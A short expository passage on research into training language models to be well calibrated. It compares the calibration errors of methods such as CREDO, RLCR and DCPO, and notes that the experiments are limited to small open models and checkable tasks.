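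CREDO also stayed better calibrated when the task changed. After training on code, it had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO. Nobody has compared CalibSFT, CREDO, the companion and RL-ARC under the same conditions, so there is no basis for ranking them.

All these experiments use open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all use the Qwen family. The tasks are mathematics, code, classification and short factual questions, where a program can check the answer against a key or a set of tests. Fan and colleagues suggest extending their method to open-ended writing by replacing the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one, but they haven't tested this. The rewards would then depend on a learned verifier, which may be miscalibrated.

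None of these papers reports that a developer has used a confidence reward to train a frontier model. Some of the researchers work for companies that build large models, including Amazon and Alibaba's Qwen unit, but they present their methods as experiments on small open models. Developers may use such rewards without disclosing it.
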